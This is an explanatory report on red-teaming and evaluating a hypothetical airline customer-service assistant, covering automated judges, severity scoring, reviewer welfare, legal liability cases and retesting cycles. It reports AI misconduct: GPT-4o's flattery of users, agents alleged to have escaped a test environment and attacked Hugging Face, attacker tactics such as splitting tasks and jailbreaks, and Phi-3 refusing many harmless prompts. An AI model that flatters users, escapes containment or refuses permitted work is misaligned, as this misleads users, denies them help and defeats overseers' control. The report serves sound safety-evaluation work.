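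*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes how this works under deadlines. A researcher spent 12 weeks with a university team building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The teaching experts reworded the criteria after seeing the chatbot's replies next to an automated judge's scores, but they made only minor edits because they couldn't see how a new wording changed the scores. The developers suspected that a criterion was unimportant if most scores on it were perfect. That reasoning makes sense for comparing two models, but not for deciding whether to release one. The airline would want to keep checking for leaked itineraries even if the last 3,000 conversations had none.

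Reviewers' standards can also shift while the rubric stays the same. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The reliability of their overall scores was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings. Answers to yes-or-no questions about fare rules should be steadier than scores out of ten for a research idea, but the airline can still check for drift by slipping the same few conversations into each batch and seeing whether the labels change. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist for automated judges, asks teams to disclose whether they changed the criteria after tuning the judge and how they decided to stop.

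### Scoring the request and the response separately

A single label of "acceptable" or "failure" can hide why a conversation went wrong. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a scheme from Scale AI, which sells this kind of testing, in which graders give each conversation two scores. The first is for what the user asked for. Graders assign it before they read the response, because the same request looks more malicious when the answer is dangerous than when it is harmless. The second score measures how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm. Graders judge this by what the user would still have to supply. For example, someone who receives an explanation of an attack still has to write the code, while someone who receives working code only has to choose a target.

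The two scores together set the severity, from P0 (critical) to P2 (medium). A program that scans for security holes is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code but a critical one if the user named a victim. Because attackers split a job into harmless-looking pieces, graders score the whole conversation. They ignore cover stories such as "I am a penetration tester". Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure.

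The airline could adapt the scheme to itineraries, with severities it chooses itself:

| What the customer asks for | The assistant refuses | The assistant confirms that a booking exists | The assistant gives the flight and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own itinerary, after passing the identity check | Failure: customer not helped | Failure: customer not helped | Acceptable |
| A relative's itinerary, with a plausible reason but no permission | Acceptable | Medium | High |
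| A former partner's itinerary, after making threats | Acceptable | High | Critical |

With one combined label, the airline could eliminate every leak by having the assistant refuse everyone, and the failure rate would look excellent. The first row of the table shows this.

Scoring requests and responses separately also shows where reviewers should spend their time. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, ten people labelled each item. Individuals matched the benchmark's labels on 88% of plain requests but only 73% of responses. A model had written those labels, so some mismatches may be the model's mistakes, but responses still seem harder to judge than requests.

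### Where automated judges match people

Attacker programs can quickly produce 30,000 conversations, which would take 3,000 hours to read at an assumed six minutes each. Teams therefore use an automated judge, a model that grades outputs against the rubric, to do most of the reading.

The largest collection of evidence on how well this works comes from medicine. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies published between January 2023 and February 2026. In the 13 that reported simple agreement with experts, it ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. In the ten that reported kappa, it ranged from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78. These averages may flatter the judges, since researchers whose judge performed badly have less reason to publish. The results also vary widely with the question:

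| What the judge had to decide | Kappa with human labels | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a reply fails to suggest professional help | 1.00 (best judge) | Reese and colleagues |
| The quality of a medical image | 0.88 | Li and colleagues |
| Whether a coding agent broke the limits on reading files | 0.85 | *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* |
| The quality of educators' dialogues and discharge summaries | 0.59 | Li and colleagues |
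| Whether a coding agent broke its instructions | 0.37 | *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* |
| Whether a reply embellishes a delusion | 0.34 (vote of three judges) | Reese and colleagues |

Model judges do well when the answer is stated explicitly in the text and badly when the question calls for interpretation. Across all seven questions in Reese and colleagues' study, the best judge's agreement with the human consensus was 0.75, close to the 0.80 between the two human reviewers. Those reviewers weren't clinicians, so the study shows only that a model can agree with careful laypeople who follow a clinical rubric.

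When judges are wrong, they tend to be too lenient. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), the judge rated how well replies were grounded in psychology 0.56 and 0.94 points higher than two human raters did, on a five-point scale. All four judges in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* passed more answers than the stricter clinician did. Leniency is the worse error for a release decision because nobody reads the failures that a judge lets through.

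A judge can also agree with people without following the rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 health conversations by reversing the meaning of the criterion, so a judge that followed the rubric should have reversed every verdict. The judge did so in 16.8% of cases with answers from one model and 32.2% with answers from another. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty, but that is unlikely to explain so large a shortfall. The judge may have applied its own standard for a good answer, which usually matches the rubric. The airline's rules often differ from that standard, so a judge that favors helpful answers might approve a generous refund that the fare rules forbid. The team can test for this by reversing a rule and checking whether the verdicts change.

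The evidence is mixed on whether using several judges helps. In Li and colleagues' healthcare review, groups of judges were among the best performers. In Reese and colleagues' study, a majority vote of three judges reached 0.74, slightly below the best judge alone.

People still have to write the rubric and produce the labels that show whether the automated judge works. Experts also have to check replies when the right answer isn't in the transcript. A judge given the fee table can probably detect a misquoted baggage fee, but if a passenger asks whether she can fly a week after surgery, a doctor should read the reply. Even then, the choice of expert affects the result. One judge in the healthcare review agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

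### What the airline's review takes in hours

Suppose the airline tests 30,000 conversations, and 0.1% of them are failures. Suppose also that the judge catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of the acceptable conversations.

| | Conversations | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 30 | 27 |
| Acceptable | 29,970 | 300 |
| Total | 30,000 | 327 |

Reading the 327 flagged conversations at six minutes each takes about 33 hours. Only one in 12 is a real failure, so almost all of that time is spent on false alarms. A judge that wrongly flagged 0.5% of conversations would cut the reading to about 18 hours.

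The airline can't report the judge's flags as its failure rate. The judge flagged 1.09% of conversations, almost 11 times the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that uses the judge's error rates, measured on examples that people have labelled. For failures, it works out as:

true failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

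With the airline's figures, the formula gives (1.09% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or about 0.1%, which is correct. But when failures are this rare, the result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the judge flagged 1.1% of acceptable conversations but the team assumed 1%, the formula would give 0.21%, about twice the true rate. The airline can avoid this problem by having people read every flagged conversation. They find 27 real failures, and dividing by the 90% catch rate gives an estimate of 30.

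The catch rate now matters most, and the obvious way to check it is to read some of the conversations the judge passed. Auditing 1,000 of them takes 100 hours, three times as long as reading everything the judge flagged. If the reviewers find no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, or about 89 missed failures among the 29,673 unflagged conversations. The judge actually missed three, and the audit had only about a 10% chance of including any of them. To lower the bound to ten missed failures, the reviewers would have to read about 8,900 conversations.

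Planting known failures gives a better measurement for less work. The team mixes 100 confirmed failures into the 30,000 conversations and counts how many the judge flags. If it flags 90, the 95% Wilson interval for the catch rate runs from 83% to 94%. The airline found 27 real failures, so it would estimate that the judge missed between two and six. Chance adds some uncertainty to that range, but it is still far more useful than a limit of 89. Two people could each read and confirm the 100 planted conversations in a combined 20 hours, plus the time to collect them. The correction that Lee and colleagues recommend allows such a set, because it measures the judge separately on good and bad outputs and the team can choose how many of each to label.

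This works only if the planted failures are as hard to spot as the real ones. If the team invents crude examples, the judge will catch nearly all of them and the airline will trust it too much. The best candidates are failures that people found in the stress tests and simulated attacks, with names and dates changed. Whoever tunes the judge shouldn't see them. The planted set also can't reveal a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet, so a small random audit is still worth doing because it might find one.

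The team has to measure the judge's error rates again when the assistant changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a judge may make different errors on different models, so using one set of error rates for two versions can make the comparison between them unreliable.

Experts may also need more than six minutes per conversation. In the university project, the teaching experts had to read each conversation, decide which criteria applied, and give a rating with a reason. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* reports that the experts soon found this too tedious, and the developers took over. The developers believed they had learned how the experts would judge, but they were now grading their own product. The airline should have its doctor and lawyers read only the conversations that need their expertise, and have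 someone other than the assistant's engineers read the rest.

### Who does the reading

The procedure described so far assumes that reviewers have time, independence and some authority. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did or managed red teaming, and many described different conditions.

Some reviewers worked from fixed keyword lists. An outside expert on a government project received four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the system would repeat them. At a social media company, each of four team members monitored a different set of keywords, and they discussed only what was on the list. Reviewers can't revise a fixed list as they read. It may satisfy a regulator, but it misses harm expressed in ordinary words. One engineer told Ren and colleagues that her company aimed to be the second least compliant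 in its industry, because regulators would go after the least compliant.

Eleven of 15 red-teamers interviewed had high hopes for automation but didn't rely on the available tools, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. The interviews didn't measure how good the tools were, and newer automated judges may do better, but the complaints are consistent with the low agreement on questions that need interpretation.

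The testers also had little power. On one project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers who defended the system, and another team consisted of four part-time interns. One tester's boss hinted that the testers should let the defenders win. A reviewer in that position may well hesitate to label a borderline conversation a failure. One woman said that her company had gradually moved the review of AI-generated pornography from men to women, after men complained or left. Ren and colleagues' evidence for this shift is mainly her account, and only two of the 17 participants were women. They recruited participants partly through referrals, so the interviews show that these conditions exist but not how common they are.

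Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support, and one participant said that staff were responsible for their own mental health. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that the work can be harmful and cites reports of red-teamers with nightmares, intrusive thoughts and lasting guilt. Content moderators, who review disturbing posts for online platforms, have similar problems, but red-teamers also have to play the abuser and get the model to produce the material. Knowing that they are talking to a machine may not help much. In one experiment the paper describes, people who gave electric shocks to a virtual character showed signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real, even when she communicated only by text.

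The work does not distress everyone who does it. When Anthropic surveyed its red-teamers, they felt positively about their tasks. Nobody yet knows how common serious harm is, and *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) noted that there was little research on the question.

Pendse and colleagues propose protections for red-teamers that are borrowed from other jobs. Actors use routines to step out of a role and then talk about how playing it felt. A red-teamer could do the same, and use a separate computer profile when playing the attacker. Managers of social workers vary their caseloads, and a test manager could rotate people between subjects. War photographers limit their exposure to disturbing images and watch themselves for warning signs, such as drinking more or sleeping badly. The proposals are sensible and mostly cheap, but their support comes from those professions rather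 than from trials with red-teamers.

The airline's transcripts would be mild compared with pornography or violence, but its testers would still spend days playing stalkers, and its reviewers would read messages from grieving or desperate customers. An automated judge makes this exposure more intense by removing most of the harmless conversations, so real failures rise from one in 1,000 of the conversations people read to one in 12. One reviewer could read the 327 flagged conversations in a full working week, but the airline would do better to divide them among several people and mix in ordinary ones. If it hires contractors, it should offer them the same support it gives its staff, because many people in these jobs get no health benefits from the company whose product they test.

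## Assessing legal and reputational risk

The reviewers' failure rate counts every confirmed failure once, however serious it is, so the airline's lawyers have to sort the failures by what could follow from them. They can begin before the tests do, with the stress testers' list of uses, and answer five questions about each use:

1. What could the assistant write or do that would give somebody a legal claim?
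2. Which law applies?
3. Who could suffer harm, including people who never used the assistant?
4. Which test would reveal the failure before release?
5. Who in the company may accept the risk that remains?

Assume that the airline flies between Canada and the European Union. Its answers might look like this:

| What the assistant might do | Law | Who could suffer | Test | Who may accept the remaining risk |
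|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise a refund that the fare rules forbid | Negligent misrepresentation, consumer protection | The customer | Role play, checked against the fare rules | Head of customer service |
| Call a real travel agency a scam | Defamation | The agency | Repeated questions about named people and firms | Chief lawyer |
| Print song lyrics or pages from a guidebook | Copyright | The author or publisher | Requests for well-known texts, compared with the originals | Chief lawyer |
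| Give an itinerary to the wrong person | Data protection | The passenger | Attempts to get past the identity check | Chief executive, and only with a second check in place |
| Give less help to customers with foreign names | Anti-discrimination law | Those customers | Identical requests with only the name changed | Nobody, once testers have confirmed the difference |
| Overlook that a customer is a stranded child or is suicidal | Negligence, consumer protection | The customer and their family | Long role play, judged by clinicians | Chief executive, on clinicians' advice |

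The last column is there so that the people who want to launch can't accept a risk that falls on somebody else. Sometimes the company can't make the decision alone. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company whose own assessment finds a high remaining risk to individuals must consult the regulator before it starts processing their data.

### False promises to customers

The best-known case closely resembles the funeral example in the stress tests. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could travel first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days, but Air Canada's policy didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied in time, but Air Canada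 didn't refund the difference.

The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, treated this as negligent misrepresentation. The customer has to prove that the company owed a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading, that it was careless in making the statement, that the customer reasonably relied on it, and that relying on it caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chat.

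Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's message linked to the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another. It awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the bereavement fares. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

This tribunal's rulings don't bind other courts, and the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out that it isn't clear the chatbot used AI at all. But the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology. Testing would almost certainly have caught the fault, because a tester only had to ask about bereavement fares and compare the reply with the page it linked to. The airline should make that comparison for every policy the assistant can quote, and repeat it whenever a policy changes.

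### Defamation

A defamation claim can come from someone who has never used the system. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in Georgia after ChatGPT gave a journalist an invented account in which he was accused of embezzlement. He lost in May 2025, in the first important American ruling on such a claim. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) sets out three separate grounds for the decision: a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he hadn't proved any damage.

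The second ground makes the case relevant to testing. To show negligence, Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done and of how OpenAI fell short. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) reports that he had evidence of neither, while OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. The passages of the order quoted in Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* show that Walters did not try to rebut this testimony. A plaintiff with their own expert may do better.

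Two rulings from 2026 went against Google. In one, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the Delaware Superior Court refused on 24 July to dismiss a conservative activist's claim over false statements by Google's AI. The case can now proceed to discovery, in which each side can demand relevant records from the other. The ruling doesn't establish that Google is liable, and the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a summary of a discussion with the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, notes that Delaware lets cases past this stage unusually easily. It also notes that Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, doesn't cover AI-generated text.

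A Munich court held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The summaries had wrongly linked two local publishers to scams, and Google is contesting the ruling (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

Warnings that the system can make mistakes helped OpenAI against Walters, but they will probably help the airline less. Few people would treat a general chatbot as an authority on a stranger's criminal record, whereas an airline's customers are entitled to think that the airline knows its own fares. The simplest way to reduce the risk from statements about other people and companies is to keep the assistant from making any. Testers can then ask it in 20 different wordings whether a particular travel agency is a scam, and count any answer other than a refusal as a failure.

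### Copyright, privacy and discrimination

GEMA, the German collecting society for music, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine songs in response to simple prompts. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled that the model had stored the lyrics and that OpenAI, not the user, was responsible for the output. OpenAI disagreed with the ruling, which was open to appeal. A week earlier, the High Court in London had decided in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image model which doesn't store copies of its training pictures isn't itself an infringing copy. The law on whether a model contains copies of its training data is therefore unsettled, but lyrics reproduced in its output are easy to detect. Testers can ask for well-known lyrics and guidebook passages and have a program look for long runs of words that match the original.

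Testing outputs won't reveal how a supplier obtained its training data. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and nobody could have discovered the downloads by testing its model. The airline has to cover this risk in its contract by having the supplier promise to pay for any claims over its training data.

The simulated attacks already cover most of the privacy testing, and the lawyers add the legal consequences of a leak. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It also usually gives a company 72 hours to report a leak to the regulator, so the airline has to test whether it would notice a leak. If the assistant's logs don't record whose itinerary it gave to whom, the airline can't meet the deadline.

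To look for discrimination, testers send pairs of requests that differ only in the customer's name. Suppose they send 1,000 pairs and the assistant treats the two customers differently in 60 of them, favouring one group 45 times and the other 15 times. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 7,000 tries. The airline can be liable even if it didn't intend the difference, because European and Canadian law also cover practices that appear neutral but put one group at a disadvantage.

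### Children and people in distress

The largest group of current cases concerns these users. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They coordinated the suits and share outside lawyers, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They allege that ChatGPT assisted with or failed to discourage suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions.

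AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the states also allege OpenAI misled people into believing that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children and works with outside experts. The incidents in the suits may all predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states doubt that this version is any safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of its protections don't work as intended.

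The suits are at an early stage, and courts may reject much of them. But the legal theory is already useful to a company planning a release, because it is based on the gap between what the company promised and what the product did. Florida had made a similar case in June. In the *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General compares OpenAI's advertisements with reports of harm and objects that the advertisements don't mention ChatGPT can be wrong.

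The airline's lawyers should therefore collect every claim that marketing plans to make about the assistant and ask which test supports it. If the website will call the assistant "safe for the whole family", someone needs to have tested it while playing a 14-year-old who has missed the last connection and is alone at the airport. The role play with distressed customers in the stress tests covers part of this. If no test supports a claim, removing the claim is usually cheaper than commissioning a test.

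### Two launches that went wrong

A company can embarrass itself without breaking any law. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black and Asian soldiers when users asked for German soldiers from 1943. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people within weeks of introducing the feature. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where doing so was clearly wrong.

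The right kind of test would easily have caught this. Gemini would have done excellently on Microsoft's test for gender bias, which uses neutral prompts. The fault appeared in requests with a specific historical answer, and to find it a tester had to think of checking whether fixing one problem had caused another. The airline could make the same mistake if it trained the assistant to be more sympathetic after complaints from bereaved customers and then tested only for sympathy. It should also test whether the assistant now promises them too much.

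OpenAI's failure in April 2025 is more troubling, because some expert testers had said before release that the behaviour of an updated GPT-4o felt slightly off. The update made the model flatter users, praising bad ideas and endorsing their doubts and anger, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. By its own account, OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because automated evaluations looked good and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it.

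More testing would not have helped much there, because the company already had the relevant warning and gave it too little weight. The incident began as an embarrassment, but flattery has since become a legal matter. The eight states cite the sycophancy of some OpenAI models as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged. To avoid overlooking similar warnings, the airline could let any tester put a concern on the release agenda, even without a number to support it, and require a named manager to answer it in writing.

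The airline can look for embarrassing outputs by giving a sample of transcripts to people who didn't work on the project and asking which one they would least like to see in a newspaper. The number of failures matters less here than in the legal analysis, because a single screenshot can damage the airline's reputation.

### What the law requires companies to test

Most of the new AI laws that deal with testing apply to the developers of the largest models:

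| Law | Whom it covers | What it requires | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Evaluating the model, including by adversarial testing, documenting the results and reporting serious incidents | In force for new models since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Providers that choose to sign | A written safety framework, and a report to the EU's AI Office on each model's risks and tests | Published July 2025 |
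| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Publishing a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, following it, and summarising the assessments when releasing a model | In force since January 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of products, now including software and AI | No duty to test, but liability for defects without proof of fault | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

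OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets the first three. Before release, OpenAI tests covered models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons, and for signs that people could lose control of the models. Under the framework, severe harm includes any single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. For harmful manipulation, such as covert influence campaigns, OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

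Even the worst month of false refund promises would fall far below that threshold. The airline's supplier can comply fully with all three without ever testing whether the model quotes a fare rule correctly. The AI Act does require testing of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses like applicant screening. A customer-service assistant would normally fall outside the high-risk category. The Act's main requirement for it is that customers know they are dealing with a machine.

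The Product Liability Directive could affect the airline more. It covers death, injury (including recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of private data, but not purely financial losses, so Moffatt could not have used it. A passenger who falls ill after the assistant wrongly clears her to fly might be able to. She would have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The airline might count as the manufacturer if it puts its own name on the system. If a defendant withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court must presume that the product was defective, so a defendant can lose a case because test records are missing.

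For most of what the airline's assistant does, the pressure to test comes from older, general law. Moffatt's claim rested on ordinary negligence, and the eight states rely on consumer-protection statutes. Neither sets a required amount of testing, so the company has to argue afterwards that it took reasonable care.

### Where the law limits testing

Some tests are illegal. US federal law makes it a crime to produce or possess sexual images of children, including computer-generated ones that look real, and contains no general exception for safety testing. A red team therefore can't prompt an image generator for such pictures and count how often it produces them. Testers can check separately whether the model makes sexual images of adults and ordinary images of children. If it can do both, they should assume it can combine them. They can also switch off image generation and test whether the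 filter rejects written requests. Both methods leave some doubt about what the finished system can produce. In November 2025, the British government proposed a law that would let authorised developers and child-protection groups directly test whether models can make sexual images of children.

If the airline's assistant later accepts photographs, its reviewers might see an illegal image that a customer has uploaded. They need instructions from a lawyer before they start reviewing, because copying the image into a bug report could be an offence.

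Tests can also break the law when they reach other people's computers. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents running on experimental models attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped the test environment. The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and objects to both the attack and OpenAI's assurances that it ran such tests under strict control.

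Other states want to restrict the testing itself. Fifteen attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop all tests of the kind that led to the hack until it shows that it can control them, according to a statement by the Iowa Attorney General (2026). Arkansas's suit also seeks a pause on advanced model testing, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026). A long pause would hinder safety work, because developers also use hacking tests to find out how dangerous a model is before they release it. The narrower demand, that a company first prove its test environment is closed, is easier to justify.

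### Test records in court

OpenAI won against Walters partly because it could show what it had done to reduce errors. Air Canada, by contrast, gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot and relied on contract terms without supplying the contract. If it had produced a log showing that it had checked the chatbot's answers against its policies, it could have argued that it had taken reasonable care, though it might still have lost because the answer was wrong.

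The same records can badly hurt a company if they show that it knew about a danger and sold the product anyway. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, which a defendant pays as punishment in addition to compensating the victim. Ford's crash tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank was vulnerable in rear collisions, and inexpensive changes would have made it safer. An AI company's red-team report could be used as the same kind of evidence. The eight states already quote OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face incident against it.

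Avoiding tests or written records is a poor way to reduce legal risk, because negligence also covers what a reasonable company would have found out, and a company without records can't show that it tried. Having lawyers direct the tests gives limited protection. In the United States, legal privilege can keep communications with the lawyers confidential, but it doesn't hide the underlying facts, so a company whose tests found a leak would still have known about it. Once the company expects a lawsuit, it also has to preserve the records it has.

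The most dangerous document is a list of serious failures with no decision next to them. For each finding, the airline should record what the testers saw, what the engineers changed, whether a retest succeeded, and who accepted the remaining risk and why. It is also useful to record the foreseeable conditions under which the reason for accepting a risk would stop holding, as OpenAI commits to doing in its framework. For example, the airline might write that it accepts the risk of occasional wrong refund promises as long as staff approve every payment above C$500. Anyone who later removes the approval step would then know they have to reopen the decision.

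### When an expected loss misleads

For common, modest losses, the airline can multiply the number of failures by the cost of each. After 30,000 tests without a failure, there could still be up to 40 failures a month. If each is a wrong refund promise that costs about C$800, roughly what Air Canada had to pay, the airline would lose C$32,000 a month, or C$384,000 a year. This assumes the worst failure rate consistent with the tests, and that every customer relies on the promise and claims the money. If a safeguard would prevent most of these promises for C$10,000 a month (also an assumed figure), the airline should probably buy it.

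Even here, penalties may exceed compensation. Arkansas is asking for $10,000 per violation, and PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida is seeking up to the same amount. If a regulator counted each wrong promise as a violation, 40 a month would expose the airline to $400,000 in penalties, more than 12 times what it would owe its customers. Courts may count violations differently or impose far less, but the airline's potential liability depends heavily on whether customers or a regulator bring the claim.

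The method doesn't work for the leaked itinerary. Suppose that one leak in 1,000 leads to a serious assault, and that an assault costs the airline C$20 million. The same 30,000 clean tests are consistent with anything from no leaks to 40 a month, or 480 a year. The expected loss is therefore between zero and C$9.6 million a year, and the airline can't use the tests to choose a figure within that range. The assumed assault rate of one in 1,000 leaks is even less certain. A manager who wants to launch can pick low numbers for both the leak rate and the assault rate, calculate an expected loss of a few thousand dollars, and rank the leak below the refunds.

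An average also differs from the loss in any single year. The airline would pay nothing for assaults in most years, but in one year it might pay C$20 million, which could bankrupt a small carrier. The cost can also grow far beyond that of one victim's claim when many claims share a cause. Meta's August 2026 settlement over harm to teenagers, which resolved claims by nearly every state, came to $18 billion.

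Money is also the wrong measure for an assault on someone who never agreed to the risk. If the case reached court, a spreadsheet showing that the airline had priced the assault and launched anyway would be prominent evidence against it. For harms like this one, the airline should instead hold the release until testers have tried and failed to get past the booking system's second identity check.

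## Fixing, retesting and deciding when to stop

The airline now has a list of confirmed failures and, for each one, the name of the person who may accept the risk. If that person doesn't accept it, engineers have to fix the failure, and each fix changes the system. The model receives the assistant's instructions in every conversation, so a new sentence about bereavement fares can also change an answer about baggage, and the airline has to test again. One pass of testing, fixing and preparing to retest is called a testing round.

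How much of the old evidence survives depends on what changed:

| Change | What becomes doubtful | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| New model from the supplier | Every result, including the automated judge's error rates | Everything |
| Edited instruction | Every kind of conversation | All earlier failures and a new sample of ordinary conversations |
| Stricter filter | Which messages it blocks | Stored transcripts, without running the model again, and new attacks on the filter |
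| New tool or data source | Tasks that use it, and resistance to instructions hidden in what it returns | Those tasks and the prompt injections |

The supplier may update the model on its own schedule, so the contract should let the airline keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

### One round, from failure to review

Suppose the assistant promised a grieving customer a refund that the fare rules forbid. Testers replay the conversation 50 times, and the assistant makes the promise in six of them (invented figures). They can compare this 12% rate with the rate after the fix. Even if the promise never recurred in the replays, they should keep it on the list, because a failure that occurs in 1% of runs has a 61% chance of not appearing in 50 runs.

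Next they look for the cause by changing one thing at a time. If the promise disappears when they delete an outdated policy page from the assistant's data, the page was probably the cause. If it disappears when they remove an instruction to be flexible with upset customers, they have to rewrite the instruction. If neither change helps, the problem may come from the model itself, which the airline can't retrain. The airline can still add a rule or a filter, or have a program look up the fare and write the sentence about the refund. The program is the most reliable of these because it works even when the model doesn't follow a rule.

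The engineers then run regression tests, which repeat the inputs that caused earlier failures to check that the fixes still hold. Because the assistant's replies vary, it can fail one of these tests by chance. If the airline has 200 stored tests and the assistant passes each of them 99% of the time, at least one will fail in 87% of reruns even if the assistant hasn't changed. The team should run each test several times and check whether its failure rate has risen. If the assistant leaks an itinerary, however, one failure is enough to stop the release. A clean result can also mislead, because the failure rate could still be as high as 6% after 50 new runs without a false promise.

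Some of the stored tests have to be requests that the assistant should grant. After a strict new rule about refunds, it might turn away a bereaved customer who is owed a refund because the airline cancelled the flight. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) tell organisations to verify that fixes don't introduce new problems, and they consider red teaming without such follow-up a performance.

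Testers who know about the fix then try to get around it. They might mention a hospital stay instead of a death, or plead in another language. Reviewers read the new transcripts, and the person responsible for the risk either accepts what remains of it or sends the assistant back to the engineers.

### Microsoft's break-fix cycle

Microsoft followed a similar procedure for Phi-3, a family of small models released in April 2024. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes a five-stage "break-fix" cycle. The developers collected examples of safe answers, trained the model on them, and ran safety tests to pick the most promising versions. A separate red team then attacked those versions, and the developers used the weaknesses it found to choose the next examples. The red team imitated both users who directly ask for harmful content and users who try public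 jailbreaks, encoded text or gradual escalation.

After several rounds, the models produced 75% less harmful content on average in response to a set of red-team prompts. That figure probably overstates the cycle's benefit, because the developers had written some of their training examples to correct faults that the same red team had reported. In a separate test with automated attackers, the finished models still gave at least mildly harmful answers in 10.7% to 12.3% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 15.0% for Phi-2, an earlier Microsoft model.

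The cycle also left the models refusing many harmless requests. XSTest, a public benchmark, contains 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones, some of which only sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a computer process.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
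| Meta's Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 81.5% | 2.4% |

Haider and colleagues describe this as a well-known trade-off between being helpful and being harmless. But the last row suggests a developer can do much better than Phi-3 did. Meta's model refused slightly more of the harmful prompts than Phi-3-medium and only a fifth as many of the harmless ones. A team that tracks only harmful answers would see steady progress from round to round and not notice that its model was also refusing harmless prompts.

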